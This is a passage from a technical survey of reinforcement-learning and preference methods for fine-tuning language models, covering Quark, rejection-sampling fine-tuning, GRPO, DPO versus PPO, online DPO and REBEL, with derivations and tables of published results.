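*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) argued that deep reinforcement learning is "highly sensitive to variance in the reward function", and that methods such as PPO therefore need additional models, "often doubling the number of learnable parameters", and special heuristics to stabilise training.

They cite two papers for the claim about variance. Agarwal and colleagues study differences between training runs, and the other paper, on Rao-Blackwellized gradients, reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Neither paper studies noise in a reward function, and the problems they address can both occur when every score is exact. For example, the two-response policy without a baseline needed 441 samples even though its rewards contained no noise. The claim about parameters is true of a separate critic as large as the policy, but not of a small value head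 or of the critic used with the largest InstructGPT model.

### How Quark works

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, replaces the critic with a sorting step:

1. The original model writes a continuation for every training prompt. A scorer gives each one a reward, and the trainer stores them all in a data pool.
2. The trainer sorts the whole pool by reward and divides it into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own special token, from r_1 for the worst to r_K for the best.
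3. The trainer draws samples from all the quantiles, puts the matching token in front of each prompt, and trains the model to predict the stored continuation.
4. The model writes new continuations with r_K in front of every prompt. The trainer scores these, adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

When the model is used, the prompt always starts with r_K. The idea comes partly from the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that predicts actions from a desired return.

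For a continuation y from quantile k, step 3 maximises

log π(y|x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, y_<t, r_k) )

where y_<t is the text before token t. The first term is the usual training objective of a language model. The second is computed exactly from both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, with the reference model first, the opposite order from PPO's penalty. Because the text comes from a stored pool, ordinary differentiation gives the correct gradient of this objective, without the missing term that affects penalties on freshly sampled text.

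Suppose that K is 5 and the pool contains many continuations of a single prompt. Given r_5, a model that fits the pool perfectly would sample only from the best fifth, making each of those continuations five times as likely as in the pool. Its KL divergence from the pool would be log 5, or about 1.6 nats. The new samples then raise the boundaries between quantiles, so r_5 stands for higher rewards in the next round. The model also trains on bad continuations, but the loss raises their probability after a low token instead of lowering it after a high one.

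### What ranking removes

Suppose six continuations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 30, and K is 3. The top quantile contains the last two. Multiplying every score by 100, or changing the 30 to 1, leaves the order and therefore the training data unchanged. In a policy gradient without normalisation, multiplying the scores by 100 makes the update 100 times larger. The score of 30 also raises the mean reward to 5.4, so with the mean as a baseline, the second-best continuation gets an advantage of −4.5 and training makes it less likely.

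Ranking does not remove errors that change the order of the samples. It also discards the size of the differences in reward, so when all the continuations are almost equally good, the quantiles still separate them and the tokens mostly reflect noise.

Quark ranks samples from all prompts together, so prompts that tend to provoke toxic text contribute few samples to the top quantile. Because the model also sees the prompt, it can avoid mistaking an easy prompt for a good continuation. But it has fewer examples of good continuations for the toxic-leaning prompts, where they matter most.

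### Quark compared with PPO

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They used 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection designed to elicit toxic continuations, and took the reward from Google's Perspective API, which rates toxicity. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
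|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

Lu and colleagues measure fluency by perplexity, which is how unexpected the text is to a larger GPT-2 model. PPO achieved most of the reduction in toxicity that Quark did. The two methods differ more clearly in perplexity, which rose by 3.0 with PPO and by 1.2 with Quark.

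The API supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the toxicity figures measure how well each method optimised that score. On these prompts, human raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. They found Quark more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO more fluent in 18%. On story-writing prompts from outside the training data, they chose Quark as the less toxic model about twice as often as PPO.

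Quark also did slightly better than PPO at controlling sentiment. But a loss that directly penalises repeated tokens reduced repetition more than Quark did, with a diversity score of 0.61 against 0.35. Combining the two raised the score to 0.67. Reward-based training is most useful when the desired property has no differentiable loss.

### The ablations

The researchers tested variants of Quark on a separate validation set, so the figures for the standard version differ slightly from those above.

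| Variant | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 13.29 |
| KL penalty estimated from the sampled token | 0.194 | 13.86 |
| Random quantile token when sampling | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| New samples always from the original model | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Best quantile only, without a token | 0.263 | 14.19 |

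The choice of samples has the largest effects. Without text that the improving policy generates using its top token, toxicity stays near 0.29. Training on the best quantile alone lowers it to 0.115, but makes the text much less fluent and reduces the share of distinct word pairs from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to a small set of texts. The lower quantiles may therefore help by keeping the model's language varied, even though the model is not meant to imitate them.

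The last row, where removing the token more than doubled toxicity, is harder to explain. If every training sample starts with the same token, that token carries no information about reward, so removing it should not have such a large effect. The two runs may have differed in some other way.

The estimated penalty did worse than no penalty, which the researchers attribute to noise. The algebra suggests another explanation. The estimate is log(π_ref/π) at the sampled token. Putting it into the training objective gives

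(1 + β) log π − β log π_ref

The last term does not depend on the parameters being trained, so with β = 0.05 this penalty would only make the likelihood gradient 5% larger. If the researchers implemented it this way, the run should have matched the one without a penalty, yet its perplexity was 0.57 higher. The exact penalty lowered perplexity by the same amount relative to no penalty, so chance variation could be as large as the apparent benefit. A separate test supports the exact penalty better, because perplexity fell as β increased, although toxicity rose slightly.

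Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run enough seeds for stable confidence intervals. They also tested only GPT-2 models, the largest of which is small by later standards. Quark saves memory because it needs no separate critic. Five quantile tokens add only 6,400 input parameters to GPT-2-large, or 1,280 per token. But the exact KL penalty still requires a reference model to process every training batch.

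### Training on the best samples

Quark's best-quantile variant is close to a simpler family of methods called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or expert iteration. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical version, reward-ranked fine-tuning. The policy generates K responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The trainer fine-tunes the policy on the best response to each prompt, then repeats the process with the new policy. Unlike Quark, RAFT ranks responses within each prompt, so responses to easy prompts are no more likely to be selected than responses to hard ones.

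K determines how far each round's training target is from the current policy. If a response beats a fraction F of the policy's responses and there are no ties, choosing the best of K samples multiplies its probability by KF^(K−1). The resulting KL divergence from the policy is log K − (K − 1)/K. This is 1.2 nats for K = 8 and 2.5 nats for K = 32, so quadrupling the number of samples only about doubles the divergence.

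Dong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B with a mean reward of 0.77. At a sampling temperature of 0.85, RAFT raised this to 2.18 with K = 8 and 2.33 with K = 32. At a temperature of 1, RAFT with K = 32 reached a reward of 2.29 and a perplexity of 4.03, while PPO reached 2.08 and 4.16. RAFT took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. Removing RAFT's optional KL penalty raised the reward without hurting perplexity.

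The comparison between RAFT and PPO reflects differences in training setup as well as in algorithm. RAFT can generate, score and train in separate stages with one model loaded at a time, so it could update every parameter on eight 48 GB GPUs. PPO ran out of memory on the same machines until Dong and colleagues restricted it to low-rank adapters. The result also depended on PPO's KL coefficient. In human comparisons on 100 prompts, RAFT beat PPO by 66 to 14 when the coefficient was 0.1 and by 44 to 32 when it was 0.05.

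*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* separates sampling from training more completely. An outer loop adds samples from the current policy to a dataset, and an inner loop improves the policy on this fixed dataset, so the trainer can reuse each sample several times. Online PPO, by contrast, must generate new responses after every few updates.

### A policy gradient with weights of 0 and 1

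If a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, wrong responses contribute nothing to the gradient in REINFORCE without a baseline. Each correct response contributes ∇ log π, the same as in supervised training on the correct responses. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats RAFT as a variant of REINFORCE.

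For example, suppose one parameter controls the probability p of a correct response, as in the earlier two-response policy. The next table compares training on correct samples alone with subtracting the mean reward, which is p. "Samples needed" is again the number that reduces the standard error to the size of the true gradient.

| p | True gradient | Correct samples only: correct / wrong | Samples needed | Mean baseline: correct / wrong | Samples needed |
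|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 / 0 | 9 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 (no error) |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 / 0.81 | 7.1 |

Both methods give the correct gradient on average, so ignoring wrong responses does not bias a single on-policy step. At p = 0.9 it also makes the estimate less noisy, because the baseline that minimises variance here is 1 − p, or 0.1, which is much closer to zero than to the mean.

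Keeping the same number of responses for every prompt changes the objective. The average gradient over correct responses alone is

E[ ∇ log π | correct ] = ∇p / p = ∇ log p

So the trainer maximises the logarithm of the success probability. In the table, this gives a gradient of 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.1 at p = 0.9, so the harder prompt has nine times the influence of the easier one, provided the policy solves the harder prompt at least once. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) derives a version of ReST in a similar way, as expectation–maximisation. One step collects successful samples from a fixed policy, and the next fits a new policy to them.

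Trainers usually take many steps on each filtered set, which moves the policy towards the old policy restricted to correct responses. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this training minimises the KL divergence from that target to the trained policy. The KL-penalised optimum also approaches this target as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero. In theory, then, all correct solutions keep the relative probabilities they had under the old policy.

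The policy can overfit because its training set is finite. If a correct solution has a probability of 1% and the trainer draws eight samples, the solution is missing from the set 92% of the time. Training then tends to lower its probability, and further rounds can compound the drop.

Discarding wrong responses also wastes information. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that nothing explicitly penalises an error that the policy keeps making. Its probability falls only because the accepted responses become more likely. If the policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the trainer generates 100 responses to get one it can train on.

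### Expert iteration compared with PPO

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

In each round of expert iteration, the policy attempted every training question 96 times. The trainer removed wrong and duplicate solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. The best performance depended on restarting from that model instead of continuing from the latest policy. PPO sampled four solutions per question and trained low-rank adapters, with a critic that shared most of the policy's layers.

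| Task and starting point | Model | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fine-tuned on human solutions | 7B | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned on human solutions | 13B | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, pretrained only | 7B | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, pretrained only | 13B | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, pretrained only | 7B | 6% | 58% | 44% |
| SVAMP, pretrained only | 13B | 5% | 69% | 51% |

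These are accuracies with one greedy answer per question. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points. Most of the differences on GSM8K are small compared with that error, but the differences on SVAMP are not. Exploration is one possible cause, because PPO often collapsed from a pretrained start unless the researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0.2, while expert iteration sampled at 1.0. But PPO did as well as expert iteration from the same start on GSM8K, so temperature cannot be the whole explanation.

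Expert iteration used about ten times as many responses as PPO when both started from the fine-tuned model, but both took about a day because PPO's memory use limited how many responses it could generate at once. When expert iteration started from the pretrained model and made four attempts per question instead of 96, it needed about as many samples as PPO on GSM8K, and its accuracy was only a few points lower.

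Havrilla and colleagues give two reasons why the simpler method did so well. The first is that neither algorithm explored much beyond what the model already knew. A 7-billion-parameter model with half the usual supervised training could solve 76% of GSM8K problems at least once in 96 attempts, and expert iteration raised this only to 80%. A better method of assigning credit helps little if the policy never tries new approaches.

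The other reason is that mathematics problems are deterministic, so the same solution always earns the same reward. When outcomes depend on chance, filtering can keep a bad decision that happened to succeed. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addresses this problem when training groups of models that can answer a question or search for information. Its method first identifies sequences of actions that reliably earn high rewards, then picks the best rollout that follows one of them.

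Havrilla and colleagues also tested reward-conditioned training. They labelled each step of a solution "[GOOD]" if at least half of the attempts to continue from it succeeded, and "[BAD]" otherwise. After training on these labels, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 45% when they asked it for good steps, against 48% for expert iteration. It often wrote valid steps after a "[BAD]" label, so it had apparently not learned what the labels meant. Quark's labels may have been easier to learn, because toxicity is often visible in the wording, while a wrong calculation step can look right.

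PPO may have an advantage when the reward is unreliable. Havrilla and colleagues cite earlier studies in which PPO satisfied human preferences better than expert iteration did, and suggest that its clipping and KL penalty reduce exploitation of the reward model. The RAFT results conflict with this, but Dong and colleagues scored their main comparison with the same reward model they used in training, and their human evaluation covered only 100 prompts.

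### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 GRPO had become a common choice for training on mathematics problems. It samples several responses per prompt, as RAFT does, but gives below-average ones a negative weight. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods, tuning each separately. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's importance weights and clipping to RAFT. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

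| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct responses. Importance weights without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT, so PPO's clipping remained useful even in a method close to supervised training. REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ even though it trained on wrong responses as well as correct ones, which suggests that how a method weights wrong responses matters.

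RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to entropy falling much faster with RAFT++. Every update made the sampled correct solutions more likely and everything else less likely, including other correct solutions. A negative weight on a wrong response instead shifts probability to the alternatives. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 kept entropy higher and improved the later results.

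The gap between RAFT and GRPO was larger on one small model. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight responses per problem. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, RAFT scored 67.0% and GRPO 71.0%. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 41.8% and 43.0%. But on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, RAFT reduced accuracy from 41.5% to 14.1%, while GRPO raised it to 50.9%.

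Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential. A version of GRPO that ignored all below-average responses also reduced the smallest model's accuracy, to 35.6%, but it nearly matched full GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their version of RAFT may also have suffered from training on wrong answers. It kept the highest-scoring response to every prompt, and the reward included 0.1 for correct formatting, so when all eight answers were wrong, it would have trained the model on one of them. A weak model gets all eight wrong more often.

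*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of feedback by computing advantages as usual and then dropping either the positive or the negative samples. Models trained on both fitted the training data best. Models trained only on negative samples generalised best to other problems, but fitted the training data much less well with a limit on answer length. Positive samples seem to matter most for learning the training task, and negative ones for keeping the policy from specialising too narrowly.

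Rejection sampling remains a common way to train models that act over many steps, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it standard. The paper's method also tries to use failed episodes, by having a second language model judge each step and training on the good ones.

Other recent systems combine filtering with reinforcement learning. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) fine-tunes a model on selected reasoning examples before reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for physical tasks, filters between two phases of reinforcement learning. The policy from the first phase generates four solutions per question, and the best are used to retrain a clean pretrained model, which then enters the second phase. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, then trains with GRPO on fresh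 continuations of them. This combination did better than GRPO alone on programming tasks.

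## 2023 to 2026: direct preference optimization compared with PPO

Quark and rejection sampling replaced the policy gradient with a supervised loss, but they still sampled and scored new responses during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both steps by training the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons, using almost the same loss that trains a reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

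### From the optimal policy to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), and solved it for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term needs only the probabilities that two language models give to one response. The second term is hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

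The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward-model training assumes, removes it. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the model gives the probability of that preference as σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Replacing π* with the policy π and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

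L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the two models give these log-probabilities:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −40 | −38 | 2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 |

The log ratios differ by 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the loss is 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

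The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight β(1 − 0.62) = 0.038. If the policy had ranked the rejected response higher by the same margin, the weight would be 0.062. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO removes the reward model, the value network and sampling during training, but keeps β and the reference model. The earlier calculation for a 7-billion-parameter policy gives 126 GB for the models, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Because the responses never change, a trainer can compute the reference log-probabilities once and then unload the reference model. The gradient also has no sampling noise from the policy, although inconsistent labels and the random choice of pairs for each batch still add noise.

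DPO still needs someone to produce preference comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the response pairs from the reference model. If the pairs come from a public dataset and the model that generated them is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

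### Where the lost probability goes

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. In the example, policy log-probabilities of −46 and −49 would give log ratios of −6 and −11, and the same loss of 0.47. But the preferred response would be about 400 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected one about 60,000 times less likely. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the data contains no comparison showing whether these are any good. PPO would sample and score some of them.

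*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a harmful case of DPO training on pairs of responses that chat models had written to unsafe prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training favoured one refusal over a very similar one, and both became less likely. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a simpler test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

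*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example with three responses. The reference model chooses each of the first two half the time and never chooses the third. The only comparison in the data ranks the first response above the second. DPO's loss approaches zero as the probability of the second response approaches zero, so a policy that gives the third response 90% and the first 10% fits the data perfectly. PPO's KL penalty would rule this policy out, because the divergence is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never chooses.

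They also prove that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the comparisons also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minimisers that PPO cannot reach. The theorem does not show which solutions gradient descent finds. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, however, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

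### Comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on dialogue and programming tasks. Their iterative DPO generates new responses with the current policy, labels them with a reward model or test cases, and repeats the process.

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
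| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS programming, introductory | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS programming, competition level | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue models started from Llama 2 7B and the programming models from Code Llama 34B. On APPS, each programming model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten.

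The score of zero on CodeContests comes from training on correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset rather than programs the policy had written. After one pass through the data, the policy produced meaningless code. DPO's results on SafeRLHF also depended on how well the policy and data matched. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO reached a safety rate of only 55.4%. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step made the responses much less helpful. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was also far less helpful.

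PPO needed careful tuning to outperform DPO. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalisation, PPO scored 18.0% on introductory APPS problems, worse than iterative DPO and less than half the score before training. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3% and a moving-average reference model to 44.4%. Even tuned PPO did not improve the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, which scored 30.0% before training and 29.4% after.

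In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap on general tasks. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and used the same prompts for PPO. The averages below cover six categories of ability, and the last three columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

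| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points overall. Its mean safety advantage of 2.3 points comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model less safe, but PPO did so to a lesser degree. Its advantage in coding is more consistent across datasets. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's average varied by 6.3 points between the best and worst of these datasets.

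A better reward model can also improve PPO's results without any change to the policy. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, though the overall average rose by only 0.6 points.

### The same loss with online and offline data

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its value network and its source of data, so these comparisons cannot show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the data. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed target instead of pushing it up without limit. The offline version trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The online version trained on pairs sampled from the current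 policy, with the winner of each pair chosen by a preference model fitted to the same comparisons.

The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model labelled the original data and evaluated the results in place of human judges. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. The researchers pooled several hyperparameter settings for the offline version but used only one for the online version, so lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training did worse.

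They then tested whether online training simply sees better data:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline. This policy had seen the same responses and labels as the online one, but it did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. On Chatbot Arena it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to be recent but do not have to come from the exact current policy.
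- **Quality.** They generated pairs with the final, much stronger online policies. Offline training on these improved only slightly on the starting policy. Data from a source close to the starting policy helped more.

The offline policies picked the preferred response from a pair in the dataset with 60 to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed near or below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Both kinds lowered the probability of the dataset's preferred responses, and the offline policies lowered it more. A fall in that probability is therefore harmless if the policy shifts to better responses, and online training checks this by scoring the responses the policy currently writes.

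### Online DPO

These results suggest keeping DPO's loss but not its fixed dataset. In online DPO, the policy samples two or more responses to each prompt, a scorer picks a winner and a loser, and the trainer applies the DPO loss to that pair. Like PPO, this requires sampling during training and usually a reward model, but it doesn't need a value network.

In the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. *Humanline* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons and similarly concludes that online DPO closes much of the gap but not all of it. It also cites a test in which PPO trained on static data performed about as well as offline DPO. Much of PPO's advantage thus seems to come from its data.

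A trainer can also reduce synchronisation by updating the policy that generates responses only every few steps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this semi-online training and reports that both semi-online and fully online DPO significantly outperformed offline DPO on both verifiable and open-ended tasks. On open-ended tasks, the researchers used intervals of 5 and 10 steps because 100 was too unstable. On verifiable tasks, response lengths collapsed in online DPO unless the researchers also updated the reference model. Sampling fresh responses therefore brings back some of the instability that DPO was meant to avoid.

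### REBEL

DPO learns only which response won, and discards the size of the difference. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, keep that information. They start from the same formula for the reward, but use the policy π_t from the start of the current round as the reference. Subtracting the rewards of two responses y and y′ to the same prompt again cancels Z(x). The trainer then minimises the squared error

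[ (1/η) ( log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) ) − ( R(x, y) − R(x, y′) ) ]²

where 1/η plays the role of β. Suppose 1/η is 0.1 and the log ratios differ by 5, as in the DPO example, so the first part is 0.5. If the rewards differ by 2, the loss is 2.25 and training continues until the log ratios differ by 20. If the rewards differ by only 0.1, the policy has already gone too far, and the loss pulls it back until they differ by 1. DPO would keep increasing the difference in both cases.

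REBEL is also close to the policy gradient. On the first step of a round, both log ratios are zero, and the update multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its own reward minus the other's. This is REINFORCE with the other response's reward as the baseline. In later steps, the regression target limits how far the policy moves, so REBEL needs neither PPO's clipping nor a value network.

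The comparison of the methods used Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

| Model size | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 24.9% | 42.7% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 28.2% | 53.7% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 45.2% | 68.4% | – | 77.6% | 78.1% |

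The results for the two smaller model sizes are averages over three seeds. At those sizes, REBEL's win rate is about 3 points higher than PPO's. Each evaluation used 600 summaries, which gives each win rate a sampling error of about 2 points. At 6.9 billion parameters, the PPO figure comes from Huang and colleagues, and the difference is negligible. REBEL used less memory and time than PPO, and DPO used less than both.

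The 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model shows a drawback of not sampling during training. Its reward model score was 2.40, close to PPO's 2.37, but its KL divergence from the starting policy was 64 nats compared with PPO's 27, and its win rate was 14 points lower. DPO's loss includes the reference model but controls the policy's behaviour only on the responses in the data.

Training on the reward differences themselves, as REBEL does, gave a small advantage over DPO when both methods had good data. Gao and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained on the best and worst of each five. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction benchmark, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 44.9%, and one round of REBEL on the same data raised it to 48.3%. Two more rounds of REBEL raised it to 49.7% but lowered the score on Arena Hard, another benchmark, from 34.5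 to 30.0.

### Why sampling helps without new human labels

A reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that direct preference optimization and PPO with a learned reward model reach the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

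Their experiments nevertheless found a gap of 10 to 12 points in win rate between online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries. They used DPO's loss and the same hyperparameters for both versions, and trained the reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons as the offline policy. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked first and last. Online training even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

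Swamy and colleagues propose that online DPO does better than offline DPO because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On their account, a network can learn a simple rule for judging from fewer comparisons than it needs to learn how to write. Online training then searches only for policies that do well by that rule, while offline DPO has to learn the harder task directly from the comparisons. Several other explanations did not fit, since the regulariser was the same in both versions and nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped.

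In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. Separate reward models also judged new comparisons more accurately than policies used as judges, which agrees with the results of Tang and colleagues.

The hypothesis predicts that online training will not help when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, where the online version gained at most about 1 point. They then rewarded overlap with a human-written summary that the model did not have access to, and online training gave no improvement. Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two words leave little room for improvement, and a reward model without the human summary may be too inaccurate to guide training.

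### Preference losses in recent models

Online reinforcement learning has displaced offline preference losses most clearly in reasoning. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both used on-policy reinforcement learning, and the developers of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also trained on freshly sampled responses. One of DPO's main attractions is that it needs no separate reward model, but with a verifiable reward, online reinforcement learning does not need one either, because a program can score every new response the policy generates.

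DPO remains in use as a stage before reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's developers, for example, trained its reasoning models first on worked examples, then with DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Developers of closed models seldom describe their training in enough detail to show whether they do the same.

The performance gap between offline and online training may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compares methods for training models to judge code. At 1.5 billion parameters, offline DPO did worse than random choice and trailed GRPO by 23.3 points. At 14 billion, it trailed by only 6.7 points. Tang and colleagues had found that larger policies did not close the gap, though they used older models and a different task. In *Aletheia*, a version of GRPO that takes several updates on each batch of responses came within 6 points of full GRPO at the smaller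 sizes. It also used less computation than DPO when the total for DPO included creating its preference data.

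## 2023 to early 2025: policy gradients without a value network

Online DPO and REBEL train on newly sampled responses without a value network, but they replace the policy gradient with a different loss. From late 2023, several groups removed the value network and kept the policy gradient. They went back to REINFORCE and computed the baseline from the rewards of other responses, usually to the same prompt.

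### ReMax

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *ReMax* that fine-tuning a language model is an easier problem than the one PPO solves. In a strategy game such as StarCraft II, episodes take a long time to simulate, the same action can have different results, and rewards arrive throughout the game. By contrast, a language model produces a response quickly, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the reward model gives a single score at the end.

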